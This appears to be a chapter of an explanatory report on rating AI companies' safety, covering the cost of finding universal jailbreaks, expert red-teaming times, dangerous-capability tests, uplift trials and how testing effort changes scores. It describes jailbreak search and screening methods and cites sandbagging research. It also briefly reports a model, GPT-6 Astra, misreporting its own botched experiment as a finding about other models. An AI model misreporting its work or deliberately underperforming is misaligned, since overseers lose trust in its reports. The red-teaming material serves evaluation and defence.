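The averages in the table come from dividing the money spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker would stop at the first one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what that attacker should expect to pay. Their imagined attacker tests each candidate attack on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. Survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests, which is enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. In simplified form:

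expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one passes

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates survive the screen, and 2% of all candidates are universal. Each candidate takes 8 attempts, and those that survive take another 95, so the average is 12.75 attempts, or about $1.28, per candidate. The attacker has to try 50 candidates on average to find a universal one, at an expected cost of about $64.

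The full formula then raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-duplicates. This adjustment is debatable, because someone drawing at random from a pool is as likely to pick one of 20 near-duplicates as one of 20 different jailbreaks. It makes more sense as an allowance for patching, since a company could block 20 variations on one idea at once.

The results depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends time and money. The table compares an attacker who screens candidates first with one who runs the long test on every candidate.

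| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening alone makes a jailbreak five to eleven times cheaper. Timm and colleagues label safeguards "strong" above $5,000 and "moderate" between $500 and $5,000, so Gemini's cyber safeguards are strong against the careless attacker but barely moderate against the careful one. The models ranked in the same order under every change of assumptions they tried, with Grok always the cheapest to break and Gemini next.

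The order of the domains depends more on how cost is measured. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but by expected cost it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. An insurer that covers cyber losses would want to know which measure to use. Expected cost is closer to what an attacker faces, but it includes the doubtful adjustment for near-duplicates.

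### What the 75% bar does to the judge's mistakes

The judge uses a small OpenAI model to score how far a response complies, whether it addresses the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response must pass on all three scores to count as a success. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and rechecked every disagreement. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real successes.

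False alarms have little effect here. Even at Gemini's higher rate of 4.6%, an attack that never worked would be credited with about three successes in 72 requests, far fewer than the 54 required.

Missed successes matter more. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 76% on average and barely clear the bar. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, it would score about 67% and usually fail. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because hundreds of attacks cleared the bar in other domains and ten expert-guided ones cleared it in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses make the zeros for Grok and Gemini in biology weaker evidence of good safeguards than they appear.

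The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are better supported. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the recheck counted no successful jailbreaks, which suggests that the judge was not missing many.

### What a failed search can prove

When a search finds no candidate that works, the formula divides by zero and the expected cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues replace the zero using the rule of three, which also gave the 12% bound for 25 firm-years with no events. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all candidates would work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 candidates on average.

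In the invented example, testing each candidate takes eight attempts at 10 cents each, or 80 cents, so the bound is 333 × $0.80, or about $267. The failed search would have cost $800. In general, a failed search supports a lower bound of about a third of what the testers spent on it. Testers who want to show that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million would have to spend about $3 million on a search that finds none.

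FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is hard to reconcile with its printed formula. The random search on Grok cost about $3,650 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each). If a fifth of that went on biology, where the search found nothing, the formula gives a bound of roughly $240. The paper also reports $14,200 for every model, although the attacks on Gemini cost more in total than those on Grok. It reports the same figure for attackers with and without screening, although screening should cut the bound by a factor of about 13. The figure may rest on some further assumption. FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies "over a hundredfold" depends on this figure.

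The counts make a similar case without the dollars. With no success in 1,000 random attacks, the true share for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably below 0.3%, compared with 6.3% for Grok, a gap of at least 20 times. With none in 500 expert-guided attacks the share is below 0.6%, compared with 77%, a gap of well over a hundred times. (The red-teamer picked those attacks by hand, so the second bound applies only to attacks that someone similar would pick.)

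Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" the stated sum, but even a correct bound of this kind applies to the average cost, so some attackers can spend less. If 3 candidates in 1,000 work, about one attacker in ten will find a jailbreak within the first 35 candidates, for about a tenth of the average cost, and if many people are trying, some of them will probably succeed that early.

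There can also be many working attacks even when they make up a small share of the possible combinations. If one in 100,000 combinations worked, the pool would contain about 1,000 universal jailbreaks, but a random search of 1,000 candidates would have a 99% chance of finding none.

The largest gap in the search is the kinds of attack it never tried. Timm and colleagues excluded dynamic attacks, which query a model repeatedly and adjust to its answers, because they would cost too much to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with perfect records. FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks, and it tested only chat through the companies' programming interfaces, without tools or long chains of action. In the Cognitive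 Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave said explicitly that this is not the hardest possible test.

### Expert hours at the UK institute

The UK institute measures how long its own red-teamers need to break a model's safeguards. They count an attack as a strong universal jailbreak if the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This standard is stricter than that of FAR.AI, which judges whether answers are specific and relevant but not whether they are correct.

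The best-known result compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the first system, but more than seven hours to break the second, which required developing a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

The times differ by a factor of about 40, but there is only one for each system, and how long a break takes is partly luck. If the time to a break were as random as the time until a radioactive atom decays, two equally secure systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in 20. An old public trick was enough to break the first system but not the second, which is stronger evidence of progress. To compare companies by expert hours, a rater would need several red-teamers to attack each model independently.

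The times also vary within a single system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies describes a comparison in which breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute explains that some filters cover only one category of request, and that companies can defend a category more easily if it has few legitimate uses. A company could therefore earn a good grade for biology and a bad one for almost everything else.

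Capability is easier to measure than resistance to jailbreaks, but the institute found that it is a weak predictor of that resistance. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This result uses attack success rates, not expert hours. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. Safeguard tests are therefore useful for ratings, because they measure something a capability ranking would miss.

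The institute's red-teamers succeeded every time, and one of them broke the system in seven hours. That is an upper bound on the time needed, since someone else might do it faster. FAR.AI's figure for a model it could not break is a lower bound, but only for an attacker who uses the same toolkit in the same way. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for the models it could not break. This is why a rater shouldn't treat $14,200 as the least that any attacker would have to pay. The comparison doesn't show that an expert could break Claude Fable 5 for $1,400, because the two figures come from different systems tested at different times.

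### Attempts as a measure of effort

The institute's report covers systems released up to October 2025, and several of the companies that FAR.AI tested have released new models since July 2026. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, publishes results for some of these newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt at biological misuse would break a model's safeguards at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical misuse, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%.

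These rates are for a single attempt and don't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. Within 100 attempts, 95% of attackers would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards if every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, but only 2.9% would if each attacker repeated one attack that either always worked or never did. The model that looks safer of the two on the first attempt could even be the one that more attackers break within 100 attempts. Testers could show this at little extra cost by reporting success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

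Contest results can also provide a rough measure of effort. In Gray Swan's November contest, participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or one for every 36 messages. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, was broken about once every 330 messages, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, about once every nine. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. These averages therefore combine a skilled minority with a majority who broke nothing, and the designers of a rating have to decide which group it should describe.

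### Can effort be compared across companies?

FAR.AI's design addresses most of the objections to comparing jailbreak rates. FAR.AI tested every model with the same attacks, requests, judge and threshold, and Timm and colleagues checked the judge on models from all four companies. The limit on attempts is also less arbitrary, because attempts count toward the price. The settings did differ slightly, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol running at a lower reasoning level in the first screen. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this put them at a disadvantage, but they still did better than the other models.

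A security score in dollars depends partly on the price of an attempt, which the company being rated sets. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak but one costs five times as much to use, that model will look five times as secure. A company that cut its prices would also lower its security score. Pricing already affects the results a little. Random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, but the average cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times as high on Gemini, because the same set of attacks cost more to run there. Attackers do pay that extra cost, but it has nothing to do with safeguards. Raters should report the share of attacks that worked next to the dollar figure.

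Neither the money nor the hours include everything an attack requires. FAR.AI's estimates leave out the cost of building the toolkit, and they assume that the company doesn't notice the attempts and close the account. The institute's count of hours doesn't include the years it took to train the expert.

Attacks also get cheaper over time, even when the safeguards don't change. Models fall in price, automated attack tools improve, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker can get it in minutes, as happened with the institute's first system. Patches raise the cost again. FAR.AI shared the unredacted paper with the companies before publishing it, so the July prices may already be out of date for any model whose developer acted on the findings. An attack price of $300 in 2026 would not mean the same level of protection as the same price in 2028.

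Raters can rule out better attack tools as the reason for a change in results by running the same toolkit on old and new models in the same period, as FAR.AI did with two versions of Grok. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological jailbreaks that expert-guided attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer version.

Measures of effort also don't show how useful the jailbroken model is to the attacker. Some earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers, but newer work cited by Timm and colleagues suggests that this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.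 Under such a scheme, a $58 jailbreak of a model with little knowledge of weapons could be rated less serious than a $5,000 jailbreak of a model with extensive knowledge of them.

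## Dangerous-capability scores

The harm that a jailbreak can lead to depends on what the model can do, and dangerous-capability evaluations measure that.

Raters need to interpret dangerous-capability scores differently from jailbreak results. Weak safeguards are the developer's fault, but a high capability score doesn't indicate negligence, because the knowledge of virology that makes a model hazardous also makes it useful to vaccine developers. If raters marked companies down for high capability scores, the makers of the weakest models would get the best ratings.

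Developers have some control over the hazard. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic experimented with selectively limiting Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. A lower score achieved this way is a safety gain, provided the ability is absent and not just hidden.

### Hazard, safeguards and exposure

A simple model of misuse risk multiplies three quantities:

extra successful attacks = exposure × safeguard failure × capability

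Exposure is the number of people who try to misuse the model in a year. Safeguard failure is the share of them who get past its safeguards. Capability is how much the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Capable, well-guarded model | Weaker, unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1% | 90% |
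| Added chance of success | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 0.5 | 9 |

The weaker model carries 18 times the risk of the more capable one, although the capable model gives attackers five times as much help. The capable model becomes the riskier of the two if its safeguards fail for more than 18% of attackers. If someone stole its files and published them without safeguards, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.5 to 50, while the same theft would raise the weaker model's number only from 9 to 10.

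A company can also reduce exposure by limiting who can use a model. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the public. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

The three quantities are not independent, since a more capable model probably attracts more attackers and gives them more reason to persist. A worse problem is that nobody can calculate the third quantity from a test score. If a model answers 60% of virology questions correctly, how much it raises an attacker's chance of success is still unknown. At best, capability scores can rank models by hazard.

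### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, asks developers to report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work.

Its case study used four older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as reliably as o1 but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. Both tests are needed to distinguish these three models, because o1 scored about the same as GPT-4o on knowledge and about the same as Gemini on compliance, even though a stolen copy of o1 would be more dangerous than a stolen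 copy of Gemini.

Models without safeguards were not available for the study, so it used questions harmless enough that models with safeguards would answer them. This probably works for textbook knowledge, but less well for detailed help with a weapon, which a model would refuse to give. The compliance rates also don't measure what a determined attacker could get from the models.

Meta's report on its Muse Spark model comes close to what FAR.AI asked for. Meta tested a helpful-only version as well as the finished product. It concluded that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". A rater can largely accept the first finding, because a company has little reason to exaggerate it. The second is a claim about safeguards, which outsiders need to test by attacking them.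 FAR.AI's jailbreak tests in the summer of 2026 did not include Meta.

### From a threat to a decision

Google DeepMind's cyber evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how a company gets from a threat to a decision. The threat is that attackers will use the model to carry out serious cyberattacks. Google based its tasks on an earlier framework that picks representative attacks from records of real ones. Google and an outside partner built 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, covering four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security, which includes avoiding detection. The model worked on them using a command line, scripts and web search.

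Google compares the score with an alert threshold, which it sets below the "critical capability level" it is concerned about. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold. Google tested it further and found it more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but short of the critical level. The evaluation also included a harder set of challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish.

The alert threshold is a score, so anyone with the results could check whether the model reached it. The critical level depends on how much the model would help real attackers. No count of solved challenges measures that, so Google's staff must finally judge whether the model has reached the critical level.

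Companies often base a threshold on human experts' scores. OpenAI asks its models three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols, 156 in all. The baseline is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve people with PhDs. With so few people, that figure depends mostly on the third-highest score. The model's score can also vary by chance. Even if the questions were independent, a model whose true ability matched the baseline could easily score anywhere from 29% to 44%. A test like this can show that a model is far above or far below the experts, but it can't reliably show whether a model near the baseline is above or below it.

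### Ruling danger out

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that companies relied on biology benchmarks to help rule out serious risk as long as models did worse than experts on them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test can rule out a danger, but a high score only removes that reassurance. Suppose troubleshooting is a necessary step in making a weapon. If a model is bad at troubleshooting, even after testers have tried hard enough to bring out its ability, it can't do much for a novice who is stuck at that step. A model that is good at it may still fail to help the novice with another step that the test doesn't cover.

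Recent safety reports describe dangerous capabilities in uncertain terms. Meta wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological threat. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 crosses its threshold for helping to make known weapons, and kept the stronger protections in place. But it concluded that the model does not reach its higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. Eleven outside experts, nine in biology and two in chemistry, contributed to that judgment. They found the model good at combining published work but weak at tasks that needed a novel approach.

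OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability, while Google put Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold. Gemini may be less capable in biology, or Google may have set a more demanding threshold. Google counts a model as significant help to attackers with modest resources only if it gives complete and detailed instructions for the critical stages. It isn't possible to tell from the published conclusions which explanation is right.

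It makes more sense for a rater to treat "cannot rule out" as a commitment, and to ask whether the company then built safeguards that suit a dangerous model. Penalising the phrase would reward companies for choosing thresholds that are hard to reach.

### What nine companies reported

The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a side-by-side comparison of the companies' published evaluations, using evidence up to June 2026. The comparison for cyberattack is below.

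| Company and model | Cyber tests | Attempts that count | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 Cybench challenges; 1,507 CyberGym tasks; attacks on 50 kinds of Firefox crash | One on CyberGym; one or ten on Cybench (see below) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Hacking puzzles; 34 CVE-Bench challenges; 15 simulated networks | Twelve on the puzzles; one on CVE-Bench | "High", below "Critical" |
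| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 challenges in four skills; harder simulated attacks | Not listed | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Cybench; realistic challenges; social engineering | From one to thirty on Cybench | "Moderate" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Cybench; a test of cyber knowledge | Not listed | No risk level given |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None reported as risk tests | – | None |

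Different counting rules alone would make the scores incomparable, as they do with jailbreak rates. If a model solves a challenge on one attempt in ten, and one success is enough, its expected score is 10% with one attempt, 72% with twelve and 96% with thirty. Allowing many attempts is arguably reasonable in cyber tests, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again. A failure in a biology laboratory wastes days or weeks, so allowing one attempt is more realistic there. Even one company's rule can be unclear. The institute's grading sheets give Anthropic's rule for Cybench as the best of ten attempts in one place and the average of ten attempts in another.

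Three companies use Cybench, making it the closest thing to a common cyber test. Anthropic's model solved 96% of the subset Anthropic used, which leaves almost no room to show that a later model is better.

Biology has a common test too, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but the companies use it differently. Anthropic reported results on a version with images, xAI used only the text questions, and OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. The companies also differ in which version of their model they tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tested the version they released, while Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations and described the changes.

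Four of the nine companies published no dangerous-capability results that the institute could use, but their models may still be dangerous. In its technical report on GLM-5, Z.ai gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, one of the tests that Anthropic uses to assess risk, but presents it as an ordinary measure of performance. If a rating counted only reported hazards, a company could improve its grade by not testing. A missing result should therefore count as an unknown hazard. A rater could get the missing results by running the same tests on every company's model, as FAR.AI did with jailbreaks.

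### Experiments with people

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring harm than any benchmark, because it measures what people manage to do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI models, then compare how many in each group succeed. This comparison estimates the capability term in the risk formula.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research group formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum partly funded it. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet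 and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but a difference that size could be due to chance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

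Because so few people finished, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 1.32 adds about 2 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9.

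The headline result is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The trial does make very large effects unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much bigger gap, with success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

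The participants' experience suggests why the benchmarks had been misleading. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. More experienced users might have got more help from the same models, so the trial may understate the hazard. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

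*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger gain on computer-based tasks. In that study, 57 novices worked through eight biology benchmarks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The people and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Still, the gain was about fourfold for answering questions and an uncertain 1.4-fold or so for doing the work, which is a strong reason not to use benchmark scores in an estimate of harm.

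None of the companies reported an uplift trial of the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute graded. Anthropic had run trials with the previous Claude Opus, one of which asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. OpenAI had not mentioned one since GPT-5. For Google, the institute cites the Active Site trial, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did run a controlled experiment on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people's beliefs, but this was not an uplift trial, which measures what a model helps its users do.

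Timing is the main obstacle. Companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate for one well-known set of biology benchmarks. METR proposes running trials about every six months and using the results to check the faster benchmarks. Adding another model to a trial costs relatively little, so one trial could cover several companies. There are too few trials so far to tell whether higher benchmark scores go with greater uplift, but a rater might know after a few rounds.

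### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. On a test of 35 challenges, the difference between 96% and 98% is less than one challenge. GPT-5.5 has saturated OpenAI's hacking puzzles, and Anthropic reported that the latest models have saturated nearly all tests of that kind.

Harder tests are less precise in another way, as METR's work on AI research skills shows. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long people would take on them. The lower end was barely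 above the estimate of about five hours for the previous model.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities in work relevant to AI research are still improving quickly and, in the words of its full title, "are getting harder to measure". Models do worse when success depends on judgment. In one task described in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

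The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rater who treated a doubled horizon as a doubled hazard would be wrong by an amount that depends on the model's starting horizon.

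Even an accurate benchmark score may not predict performance on real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In November 2026, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six models met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own benchmark index. Epoch's tasks are harmless office work, though, and a model that fails them could still be a great help with a weapon.

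*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous month's round and gives some reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work. Benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models' abilities. The leading models in that round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work.

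How dangerous a flawed answer is depends on who receives it. A trained biologist might spot and fix a mistake that could cost a novice weeks of work, so the hazard from the same model can range from minor to serious depending on the user. A single capability score can't show this difference, so a rater has to decide which kind of attacker the score should describe and then find a test that involved someone similar.

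## How testing effort changes the score

A capability score depends on how hard the testers tried as well as on the model. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the best models can solve four times out of five. The estimate was about 2 hours when each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write), and about 14 hours when the limit was 50 million. Two companies could therefore honestly report those two figures for the same model.

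### What each kind of effort adds

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Some methods raise scores far more than others, and the same method can raise scores a lot on one test and not at all on another.

Extra attempts help most when the model finds out whether it has succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI keep submitting new answers within a single run. This raised scores on five benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, it added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not.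 The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring rule suits hacking better than laboratory advice, since a novice can't tell which of five protocols will work.

The token limit sets how long a model can think and work before it must stop. McFadyen and colleagues compared the limits that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones:

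| Benchmark | Typical limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains also varied widely between models. The usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro was already generous. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving very early, so a small limit doesn't always mean the test is weak.

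Cyber tests seem especially sensitive to the token limit. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest and hardest ones first. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench but did not reliably raise them on a benchmark of defensive work. A test with a low limit may therefore understate a model's usefulness to attackers more than its usefulness to defenders.

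Many models can think through a problem before answering, and testers can switch this on or off. Readers often can't tell how much thinking the testers allowed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on such models disclosed the setting.

The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds back the results and prompts it to continue. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points after Starace removed runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. It changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 6 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part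 of the effect.

METR found that the choice of scaffold had almost no effect in February 2026, when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit to 32 million barely changed the result. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, and a scaffold that imposes a plan may matter more to a model that can't plan on its own. METR's result suggests that refining a competent scaffold adds little, but a company that tests with a poor one could still badly understate its model's capabilities.

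Testing a helpful-only version matters when the ordinary model would refuse the questions, because refusals lower its score. A model that knows the answers to 70% of the questions but refuses 40% at random will score 42%. The assessed risk can also depend on the version, as in Meta's report on Muse Spark, which put the risk lower with safeguards than without them.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, is the most powerful of these methods and needs very little material. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on one worked solution to a test question. One ordinary model, which was not deliberately underperforming, then scored 10 points higher on GPQA's science questions.

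### Two companies with equally capable models

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

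| Token limit per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |

Suppose companies A and B both have this model, and both have promised to add strong safeguards if it solves 20% of the tasks. Company A stops each attempt at 2 million tokens, reports 5% and releases the model without the added safeguards. Company B allows 50 million tokens, reports 30% and adds them. A rater who prefers low capability scores will give A the better grade, although the models are equally capable and B's has stronger safeguards. Even if B's model were weaker than A's and scored 20% at 50 million tokens instead of 30%, B would still report a higher score than A.

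Any limit below about 14 million tokens would have kept the result under the threshold. Cost is a poor reason to set the limit that low. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with the 50-million-token limit, so running 71 tasks five times each, as AISI does, would cost around $3,600.

Company A used an ordinary limit and told no lies. It could just as easily have left reasoning off or tried only one scaffold. A rating that rewards low scores encourages all of these choices, and an outsider would struggle to show that any of them was made in bad faith.

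European rules create a similar incentive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must normally let independent evaluators test a new model. They may skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and one condition is that it scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. A company that tests the new model with little effort could therefore avoid the independent evaluators who might have noticed the weak testing. The Code guards against this by tying those benchmarks to its general rules for evaluations and by requiring that the company know of no other reason to think the risk has grown, but the company makes the first judgment on both points.

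High scores sell models, which gives companies one reason to test hard. A rater can therefore compare the effort behind a company's advertised results with the effort behind its safety tests. If a company gave its model 10 million tokens per problem to top a coding leaderboard but only 1 million to attempt a hacking challenge, the company should have to explain the difference.

### Models that hide what they can do

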